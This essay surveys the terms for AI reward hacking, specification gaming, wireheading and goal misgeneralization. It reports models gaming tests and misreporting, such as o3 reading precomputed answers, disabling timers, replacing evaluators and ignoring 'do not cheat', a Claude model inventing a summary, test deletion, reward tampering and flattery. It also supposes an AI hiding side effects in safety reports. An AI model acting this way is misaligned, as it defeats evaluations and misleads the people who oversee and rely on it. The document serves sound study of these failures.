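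The boundary between tampering and gaming may not be sharp. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, count tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction from gaming "somewhat imprecise". They point out that if the description of a state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle forbid every form of it. An agent that tampered anyway and still scored well would be exploiting something the designers had left out of the reward function, as the boat did.

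The meaning of "wireheading" has also shifted. In *AIXIjs* it includes taking control of the sensors, which Everitt and colleagues would put under influencing the function's information. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word for manipulating the measurement process and describes it as a subset of reward hacking. But it also describes reward hacking as exploiting a function that correctly measures what its designers built it to measure. Manipulating the measurement doesn't fit that description, so wireheading seems to be a related category rather than a subset. The distinction is still useful in practice, because ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot get control of its reward.

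### Specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna introduced "specification gaming", the main alternative to the term "reward hacking", in her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She collected cases from several older lists and defined specification gaming as finding a solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective" but fails to do what the designer intended. The term suited her examples because it does not presuppose a reward, and many of them came from evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best on a "fitness function". In one well-known case, such an algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up emissions from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues had already mentioned this case under reward hacking. Krakovna admitted that her category was "somewhat vague" and said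 that she meant clear hacks, not merely poor solutions.

By 2020 the list had about 60 entries. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. They note that this is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to achieve its objective, and a problem only for someone who wants the blocks stacked. They place the Lego agent on a spectrum with AlphaGo's Move 37, a surprising move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that turned out to be excellent. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart, so whether something counts as specification gaming depends on what somebody wanted.

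Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward function. A simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground counts as specification gaming, even though the fault was in the simulator's physics. Reward tampering counts too, since the designers wrongly assumed that the agent could not affect its own specification. "Specification gaming" therefore includes tampering, which the 2018 division excluded from "reward gaming", although Leike co-wrote both papers. Including the training environment could also make the term overlap with the failures in the previous section. One could say that the designers of the CoinRun experiment misspecified the task by always putting the coin at the far end. Krakovna and colleagues do not say this, but their definition allows it.

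### Causes and effects

Some of the names refer to a flaw in the objective rather than to a behaviour. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan and colleagues, is about mistakes in the reward function, which it sorts into three types. Designers may give the right considerations the wrong weights, measure the right concept by the wrong quantity (for instance, traffic flow by average speed), or measure the right thing over too small an area. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards of these types and trained agents on each. By Skalse and colleagues' count, five of the nine led to reward hacking, so a misspecified reward does not always produce it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) relates the two terms in the same way, defining reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting reward misspecification.

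"Overoptimization" refers to a decline in the true objective as optimization continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues studied language models and reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive to collect in quantity, they used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of humans and optimized against another, weaker one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result: the gold score at first rises like the square root of K, a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from the original, and then declines. Overoptimization also appeared when Gao and colleagues did no reinforcement learning and instead generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score. The language model never changes in that case,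 so it has not learned to exploit anything, and "hacking" seems a strange word for what it does. The 2026 paper nevertheless treats overoptimization and reward hacking as one phenomenon.

| Name | What it refers to | Relation to "reward hacking" as of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Seizing control of the reward signal | Once a synonym, now usually a subset |
| Reward tampering | Interfering with any part of the process that produces the reward | Subset |
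| Reward gaming, in the 2018 division | Exploiting the reward function without interfering with it | The rest of reward hacking |
| Perverse instantiation | Meeting a goal's criteria against its authors' intentions | Overlaps, but the goal need not be a reward |
| Specification gaming | Satisfying the letter of any stated objective | Near-synonym |
| Reward corruption | A difference between observed and true reward | A cause, though some writers use it as a synonym |
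| Reward misspecification | A mistake in the reward function | A cause |
| Overoptimization | A stage at which more proxy reward means less true reward | An effect, though some writers use it as a synonym |

### When a reward is hackable

These descriptions all rely on an informal sense of what the designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. The NeurIPS proceedings list their paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the title in the paper itself and the first line of the abstract on the proceedings page both use "Reward Hacking". In the conference version, one figure labels a proxy "gameable" while its caption uses "hackable". A reader who knew the 2018 division would expect a paper on reward gaming to leave out tampering, but this one includes it.

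The definition compares policies by their return, the total reward that each can expect to collect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Write J₁ for the return under the proxy reward and J₂ for the return under the true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Take the robot that earns reward for using bleach, with these invented numbers:

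| Policy | Proxy return (litres of bleach used) | True return (rooms cleaned) |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 3 | 8 |
| Pour | 10 | 1 |

Going from Rest to Clean raises both returns. Going from Clean to Pour raises the proxy return from 3 to 10 but lowers the true return from 8 to 1, so the pair is hackable. The definition depends on which policies are available, so the pair would not be hackable if the robot could not pour bleach down the drain.

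Suppose the designers now cap the reward at 3 litres. Clean and Pour both have a proxy return of 3, and no change among the three policies raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The capped proxy is therefore unhackable on this set, although it differs from the true reward by ranking Clean and Pour equally. But suppose the robot can also toss a coin each morning to decide whether to spend the day resting or cleaning. On average, this policy earns 1.5 on the proxy and cleans 4 rooms. Switching from it to Pour raises the proxy return from 1.5 to 3 but lowers the true return from 4 to 1, so the capped proxy is hackable when the coin-toss policy is included.

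Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A stationary policy is one whose choices, which may be random, depend only on the current state. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies are equivalent. A useful proxy that is unhackable must therefore rank these policies in the same order as the true reward.

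This is because a policy's return is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, so the return is linear in those frequencies. A small change to a policy's probabilities shifts the frequencies slightly, and unless the two rewards rank policies identically, some small shift will raise one return and lower the other. Considering only policies that come close to the best possible proxy return doesn't help, because that set still leaves room for such changes. But for a finite set of policies, as in the capped example before the coin toss, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit some state or take some action there.

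The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because it concerns whether a harmful change of policy exists, and training may never find one. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases in which a policy with a low proxy return has a high true return, such as an agent that might have solved climate change while learning to wash dishes. Missing that opportunity by optimizing the proxy is not a concern. The definition describes a relation between two reward functions, whereas most people use "reward hacking" to mean something that a system did.

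### A definition with a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that a standard almost no proxy can meet doesn't help anyone identify a good one. They want a definition that, unlike the older one, excludes functions that were never reasonable proxies and sets a threshold for hacking. The true reward multiplied by −1, for example, makes things worse when optimized, but no designer would choose it. They want a threshold because an agent that optimizes a proxy and gets mediocre results has not necessarily hacked anything.

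Their answer to both is a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily drive. A function R̃ counts as a proxy for the true reward R if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for R̃ does worse than the base policy by the true standard:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is shorter commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. When trained on the proxy alone, the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while everyone else waits. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic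 policy and insulin dosing, in a language model, and in a small grid world. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy brought the true reward below the base policy's level. This suggests that penalizing a policy for entering situations the base policy rarely visits could be a remedy.

The drawback is that whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. Suppose bleach use correlates with clean rooms under whatever policy the designers start from. The robot that pours bleach away and cleans 1 room is reward hacking if that policy cleans 8 rooms, but not if it averages half a room, because cleaning 1 is then an improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, with "reference policy" in place of "base policy", and describes it as less strict than the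 one by Skalse and colleagues.

The formal definitions can therefore disagree about a single training run. A language model's true quality might start at 5, rise to 8 during optimization and then fall to 6, while its proxy score climbs throughout. The fall from 8 to 6 is overoptimization, and it shows that the proxy and true rewards are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no reward hacking has occurred, because the final quality of 6 is still higher than the initial 5.

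### From training to tests

"Reward hacking" had nearly always involved a reward that somebody was optimizing, until language models began to cheat on tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reported such cheating on programming and AI research tasks. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program, it searched the computer's memory of running functions for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so that its program seemed to take almost no time. On another task, it replaced the evaluator with one that always awarded a perfect score.

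An earlier version of o3 cheated like this in 0.7 percent of its runs on the HCAST task set, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, another task set, where it could see the whole scoring function. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. METR thinks these figures may well be too low, because each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other caught. METR also stresses that o3, unlike the boat, could tell what people wanted. When asked ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this.

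It is not obvious that any of this is reward hacking by the definitions of 2016 to 2022, because, as METR notes in a footnote, the model "doesn't receive any reward" for its scores on METR's tasks. METR follows what it calls common usage, in which the term covers any way a model cheats, and takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training. On one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs, although there was no flaw to exploit and nothing to gain, because they looked like something that reward hacking in training might have instilled.

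"Specification gaming" widened in the same way. In 2025 Bondarenko and others at Palisade Research used it to describe reasoning models that cheated at chess. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, which proposes separate names for the older and newer senses, objects that their paper explains specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards but does not examine training. The laboratories have also adopted the newer usage. Anthropic included a "Note on reward hacking" among the task-based tests of autonomy in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks.

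*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives the broadest definition so far. An action counts as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation function, whether or not anyone trained on that function. In one test, a model has to summarize several articles, but the file for one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary for the empty file. All the leading models tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often.

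Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also have some evidence on METR's inference. They compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its specifications more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the large share of coding problems in such training. But a higher rate after training doesn't show that flawed rewards caused it. The researchers say the models may have gamed their training tasks and continued to do so in other settings, or may have generalized from training in which they did nothing wrong. They add that some of the earlier models had little chance to cheat in the harder settings, because they did not get far enough into the task.

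## The view that the names describe one failure and should be merged

One way to reduce the number of names could be to keep one for each mismatch. Shah and colleagues nearly do this when they use "or" to join "outer misalignment" to "specification gaming", and "inner misalignment" to "goal misgeneralization". The argument for treating each pair as synonyms is that, in clear examples, the second name adds no information. A reader who knows how the CoastRunners boat earned its points learns nothing more from being told that its behaviour was outer misalignment as well as specification gaming.

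In 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team applied the scheme to published threat models, which are accounts of how AI could bring about an existential catastrophe. They sorted the models by technical cause, using only the names "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization". Five of them, by Carlsmith, Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Shah, substantially involved both causes. The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. This is probably the best practical argument for merging, since different terms can hide such agreement. But it does not show that the old names were synonyms, because a reviewer can put five accounts in the same category even if their writers used the terms differently.

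DeepMind kept the scheme in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which gives specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as the "two possible sources of misalignment". Specification gaming results from an incorrect specification, and goal misgeneralization from an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new data. The two can also combine. In one experiment, researchers trained language models in settings that let them game the specification in minor ways, such as by telling users what they wanted to hear, and the models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward.

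The 2025 definition also shows how merging terms can lose a useful distinction. Under that definition, specification gaming occurs whenever the specification is flawed, whereas Krakovna and colleagues had used the term for behaviour that exploits such a flaw. Pan and colleagues' experiments showed that a flaw does not always lead to exploitation, and reporting that result requires separate terms for the flaw and the behaviour.

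Writers who accept two categories also disagree about what belongs in each. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same division but calls the first kind "goal misspecification" and says it often results from underspecification, which in DeepMind's paper is the distinguishing feature of the second kind. It treats reward tampering as a form of goal misgeneralization, although Krakovna and colleagues had counted it as specification gaming. It calls inner misalignment a "related" issue, a weaker connection than Shah and colleagues make with "or".

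### Names that machine learning already had

The argument for merging can extend beyond alignment research. Machine learning already had at least four names for failures like the coin agent's when the term "goal misgeneralization" appeared, so perhaps both alignment names are redundant.

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the right answer and a feature with no causal connection to the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and math questions by running code. In training, the factual questions came with a formatting tag. When the researchers added that tag to a math question, the agents searched the web.

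In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. They argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, which puts those problems under one name. They also point to related issues in comparative psychology, education and linguistics.

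Causal confusion comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. It occurs when the learned policy attends to features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not influence them, according to *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023). For instance, a driving policy that can read the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. The problem has other names too. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, also uses "causal misidentification". According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), many earlier researchers had encountered the problem under other names, and one work attributed it to a form of distribution shift rather than to causal confusion.

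*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is about underspecification, a property of the training setup. As Langosco and colleagues summarize it, a network can learn many patterns that explain the training data equally well, so its developers may have to supply more information to get it to learn the one they want.

All four names fit the coin agent, though they describe different parts of what happened:

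| Name | The coin agent in this vocabulary | What the name leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The coin was always at the end of the level, but only the coin earned reward | Whether the agent relied on the coincidence |
| Underspecification | The training levels did not determine whether to seek the coin or the end | Which of the two the agent would learn to seek |
| Shortcut learning | The agent learned to go right, which works until the coin moves | Whether it then does something else competently or breaks down |
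| Causal confusion | The agent responded to something that accompanied the reward but did not cause it | The same, and there was no expert to copy |
| Goal misgeneralization | The agent kept its skill at running and jumping but used it to reach the end | Why training favoured that goal |

Some researchers have already joined several of the older names together. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes shortcut learning as exploiting spurious correlations instead of learning causal relationships. Let *u* be the feature that should determine a robot's action *a*, such as the shape of the object to pick up, and let *v* be a shortcut feature, such as the background. An ideal policy satisfies

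P(*a* | *u*, *v*) = P(*a* | *u*),

so that, given *u*, the background makes no difference to what the robot does. For the coin agent, *u* would be the position of the coin and *v* the position of the end wall. Applied literally, however, the equation misses the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. Its actor seemed to follow neither the wall nor the coin but simply to go right, and a policy that ignores both features satisfies the equation. The informal idea of a shortcut still covers this agent, but this formalization does not.

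### What coherence adds

Shah and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization is a subproblem of robustness, which other researchers describe as distribution shift, underspecification or spurious correlation. They argue for a separate name because the older terms also cover systems that behave at random, whereas in goal misgeneralization the behaviour "must remain coherent".

A measure in *Spurious Tool Use* illustrates the difference. It divides the data into groups according to the right answer and the spurious feature, then subtracts the average failure rate from the failure rate in the worst group:

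Δ = R_max − R_avg

In a simplified version with two groups of levels and invented numbers, the coin is at the end in 98 percent of levels, and an agent fails 2 percent of those. The coin is elsewhere in the other 2 percent, and the agent fails half of those. Its average failure rate is about 3 percent and its failure rate in the second group is 50 percent, a gap of 47 percentage points. The gap would be the same for an agent that failed by running expertly past the coin, which has misgeneralized its goal, as for one that failed by getting stuck behind a crate, which has not.

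The reply works less well against shortcut learning, because many systems that learn shortcuts are still competent at detecting something. Shah and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. In one of their examples, a classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. It called any animal in snow a wolf, and they give its misgeneralized goal as "detect snow". Another system was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, so its goal becomes "detect rulers". If detecting snow counts as pursuing a goal, the coherence condition excludes few of the textbook cases of spurious correlation, and the new name applies to almost the same cases as the old one.

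Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because they find it difficult to separate goals from capabilities in supervised learning, where a system trains on examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, they argue, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what earns reward. On their view, the term "goal misgeneralization" adds something for agents, but it is doubtful whether it adds anything for classifiers.

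Even for agents, researchers have to decide which goal to attribute to them. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a grid collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes, in which it often destroyed all the monsters. It kept collecting shields after it no longer needed them, but less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. The goal they list for this agent, "collect apples and shields", is a description they chose, whereas the extra shields were measured.

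Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the system could quickly learn to do the right thing, and whether a system meets this requirement can depend on what is assumed. They imagine an assistant that learns how Alice books flights by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her past choices. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three. The weights (1, −5, 2) also reproduce her choices in the training examples, but on new flights they make the assistant choose expensive night flights. To show that the assistant is capable of serving Alice properly, Shah and colleagues assume that changing the three weights by hand counts as quick tuning.

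It is possible to measure coherence without naming a goal first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then recorded which object each agent reached first when a maze contained two. They tested 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that the agents had never seen. If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score for each object should predict them:

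P(A rather than B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.7 percent of the time, although nothing in the training had required consistent choices between new objects.

This is good evidence that agents can stay coherent in unfamiliar situations, at least in small mazes, but it doesn't show which goal they have. An agent drawn to crosses by a simple reflex would also rank objects consistently, and an observer could call this a goal or a shortcut. The judgement is even harder for language models. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna considers it a judgement call whether some of their failures are specification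 gaming or a lack of capability.

### Predictions and remedies

If the names are interchangeable, swapping them should not change what anyone expects a system to do. So far, the term "goal misgeneralization" has little advantage in predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues concede that it "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal. Writers on shortcuts predict that a system will prefer the feature that is easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues expect the same of goals. But neither name specifies which feature is easier. Researchers had to test the networks to find that shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' second maze followed colour.

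Many of the remedies are shared too. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, systems that keep track of several possible interpretations, and a better understanding of inductive biases. These are ordinary ways to make a system more robust. When they repeated the CoinRun experiment, the agent learned to find the coin anywhere once they placed it at random within the last fifth of each training level.

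Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do draw a distinction: goal misgeneralization resembles shortcut learning but emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. Their analysis begins with a fraction α of training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal would cost the agent true reward. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can pass as good enough. Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels where the policy's regret is greatest. For a policy π in level θ, regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return:

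G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

If training is ideal and the reward is correct in every level, the resulting policy's return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of those levels. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were less prone to goal misgeneralization than standard training, though not always.

This result supports the merging view more than the distinction suggests. The guarantee limits the loss of reward whatever its cause, so it also rules out an agent that gets badly stuck in a level it could have solved. Other researchers had already promoted this kind of training as a way to make capabilities generalize. An engineer who used it would not need to know which of the two failures to expect.

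*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a case in which the engineer would need to know whether a failure is one of goals or capabilities. Suppose a system plans with two learned models, one that predicts the consequences of its actions and another that predicts the reward those consequences will bring. Better predictions of consequences should reduce failures of capability. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, they may make matters worse, because the system will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Someone who knew only that the system generalized badly could therefore choose a harmful fix. A defender of merging could answer that the reward model has learned a shortcut, which identifies the right part to repair. However, this answer still distinguishes between goals and capabilities, only without a name for the distinction.

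Shah and colleagues also propose remedies for a system that deceives its overseers and so must in some sense "know" that they would object to its actions. Developers could look for that knowledge in the system's internal computation, or use other models to help expose it. Describing the failure only as a spurious correlation would give them no reason to expect such knowledge.

Merging the names is justified only if the distinctions between them don't affect how people predict or correct a system's behaviour. Someone told only that a system has learned a shortcut would have to expect the same behaviour, and choose the same repair, as someone told that it competently pursues the wrong goal. The same test applies to pairs of terms within alignment. "Goal misgeneralization" can replace "inner misalignment" in the strict sense only if knowing that a system searches for ways to achieve an internal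 objective would not change what anyone expects it to do next or how they would correct it.

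## The view that the names mark different failures

Some alignment researchers think instead that "goal misgeneralization" and "reward hacking" each cover several failures with different causes and fixes. If they are right, each term already makes it easy to mistake different failures for the same one because they share a name (the jingle fallacy), and merging the terms with others would make that mistake more likely.

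### Objections to "misgeneralization"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in 2023 that "goal misgeneralization" lumps two problems together. He imagined two AI systems that both seem to care about making people happy. In training they tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people who need to talk. One does pursue happiness, but its concept of happiness differs from its designers' in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it puts every human in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The other has a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour in training, though it never pursued happiness. When it gains more power, those goals no longer produce kind behaviour, and it uses most of the universe's resources for things that involve little happiness.

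Designers would have to make the system's concept match theirs, even in situations that only a very capable system could bring about, to prevent the opiates. They would have to get the system to care about one particular concept to prevent the other outcome. Soares worried that people who treat the two failures as one will dismiss both because a smarter system would know what "happy" means. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count as making them happy. But a system can understand a concept without pursuing it, so better understanding would not by itself fix either failure.

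Soares also dislikes the word "misgeneralization". Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, explains in *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread he opened in 2019, that the word suggests the AI is making a mistake by its own standards, when the outcome is bad only by the programmers' standards. Soares's example is the primates that evolved into humans and invented condoms. They had no concept of genetic fitness, so they did not wrongly extend one to a new environment. A few people have tried to replace the term with "goal malgeneralization", which Byrnes considers an improvement. The new word removes the suggestion of a mistake, but it still covers both of Soares's systems, so it doesn't resolve his main objection.

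A defender of the term can reply that Shah and colleagues define it by what a system does, and that both systems competently do something their designers did not want. A name based on behaviour is useful when nobody can see inside the system, but less useful for choosing a repair, which is what Soares cares about. Even the coin agent may not have had a single wrong goal, since its actor and critic seemed to follow different ones. Yet varying the coin's position in training helped, without anyone needing to know which of Soares's two problems the agent had. His distinction may matter more when designers cannot foresee the situations in which the intended and learned goals would lead to different behaviour.

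*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* was Soares's example of a text that mixes the two problems. Its first author, Ngo, has since criticized the term "goal misgeneralization" too, for a different reason. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) describes the term as an attempt to translate inner misalignment for machine-learning researchers, whose ontology, or stock of basic concepts, had no place for the idea. In that ontology, programmers set an agent's goal by choosing its reward function, so even the idea of giving an AI a plain-language instruction was hard to express. Ngo thinks the translation confused people. In his view, the difficulty is more that "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept" than that an agent will generalize incorrectly.

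The yellow gem experiment supports Ngo, because the training reward did not specify which object was the right one. The term "goal misgeneralization" is well defined when the designers' intention is, as in the coin experiment. But Ngo is concerned with situations nobody has thought about, where that intention is not well defined.

Ngo grants that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. He is less sure that translation did harm in the case of "out-of-context reasoning", a term of Owain Evans's that seems to have helped people do interesting experiments. One could say the same for "goal misgeneralization", since researchers have done experiments under that name too. Going back to "inner misalignment" would not end the confusion, because Hubinger keeps that term for mesa-optimizers, while Byrnes has used it for a learned value function that misjudges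 how much reward a plan will bring. Byrnes had been using all four main terms for years before he noticed that his "inner misalignment" was more or less synonymous with "goal misgeneralization", and his "outer misalignment" with "specification gaming".

### Deleted tests and absent rewards

Byrnes was less willing to broaden the term "reward hacking". In 2025, people were posting examples of OpenAI's o3 lying and cheating, and calling it reward hacking. Byrnes kept to the older sense of the term, which requires a training reward, but the examples came from deployment, where the model receives no reward.

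Byrnes saw two possible explanations for the behaviour. Perhaps o3 had got some answers right in training by cheating, and training had reinforced this, which would have been reward hacking. Or perhaps OpenAI had made its training cheat-proof, but the training had still pushed the model towards "ruthless consequentialism", which then led it to lie and cheat in deployment. The second explanation would involve no reward hacking. After another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, pointed out that Anthropic had traced a similar habit in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during training, Byrnes became more sympathetic to the idea that something similar had happened to o3. He still thought it wrong for a customer to say that o3 "reward-hacked" by editing the unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code.

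Rauno Arike proposed using "reward hacking" only for reinforcement learning, and "specification gaming" also for cases where a model follows the letter of a prompt but defeats its purpose. Byrnes replied with an imaginary customer, Harry, who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." If o3 then deletes the unit tests, Byrnes argued, it hasn't followed even the letter of the prompt, because it did the opposite of what Harry wrote. Arike agreed that the classification depends on the prompt's wording. Deleting the tests would be specification gaming if Harry had asked for code that passes all the tests, but a plain failure to follow instructions if he had asked only for debugging. If Harry had asked o3 to make the tests pass and added "don't cheat", Arike considered it a corner case that depends on what that phrase implies.

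Harry's case is plausible. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a MIRI report, reprints METR's figures for a task on which o3 cheated in 80 percent of runs. The rate was still 80 percent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 70 percent with "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, it cheated in 95 percent of runs. Unlike Harry, METR had a program that scored the result. A run could therefore score highly while disobeying the prompt, and whether that is "specification gaming" depends on whether the scoring program or the prompt counts as the specification.

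A commenter called Kei defended the broader usage with a thought experiment. In it, Kei lends a friend a test environment that Kei built with a scoring rule, and a model scores highly by behaving in a way Kei did not want. Kei argued that it would be strange if nobody could say whether this was specification gaming until the friend revealed whether the score had been used to train the model. In Kei's view, people should be able to classify the behaviour by comparing what someone wanted with what the scoring rule rewards.

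This is a good reply about tests, but it does not justify every use of the term. Kei was hesitant about ordinary prompts, where there may be no scoring rule, and granted that a model which edits tests without fooling the user is not gaming a specification. By the end Kei was leaning towards Arike's division. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues later wrote of "deployment-time specification gaming", which describes when the behaviour happened but not what caused it. Byrnes's suggestions included a deliberately long label, "generalizing from a training process that incentivized reward-hacking via cheating and loophole-finding", which is clumsy but makes the causal hypothesis explicit so that others can test it.

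### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post written after a November 2025 Anthropic study, cites Byrnes's complaint and gives the two phenomena separate names. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model learns in training to get high reward by a strategy that its developers would not have wanted the reward function to favour. Identifying it requires knowing the model, the reward function *R* that trained it, and the "true" reward *R′* that the developers had in mind. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task it has been given in words, which can be identified from its behaviour alone. In one of the post's examples, a model is asked for a haiku about nature that will be judged on its syllables and its number of nature words, and it writes "Tree tree tree tree tree" as the first line.

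The two names also refer to different people's intentions. Misspecified-reward exploitation depends on what the developers wanted, and task gaming depends on what the user wanted. For example, the post counts flattery as misspecified-reward exploitation when a model learns it from a reward model that scores it more highly than the developers intended. Byrnes would not call flattery reward hacking, even if it came from training on users' ratings, unless the average user dislikes it, and he guesses that the average user likes it quite a lot.

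Flattery is also an example of reward exploitation without task gaming, since the model has not cheated on any task it was given. Rogero describes a more harmless example from 2026. To give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI built a reward model that turned out to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, their answers were used in later training, and several versions of ChatGPT developed what looked like an obsession with goblins.

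*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the dangers differ too. Task gaming alone is mostly a nuisance, except that it could make AI systems worse at alignment research than at capabilities research. A model trying to report better coding ability may find that the easiest way is to actually improve it. Alignment research allows subtler cheating. For example, an AI system doing the research might find that a change improves another model's safety scores but also makes that model notice more often that it is being tested. It could then report only the improved scores. Misspecified-reward exploitation varies more in severity, from overuse of a word such as "genuinely" to learned deception.

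### Cheating that no reward favoured

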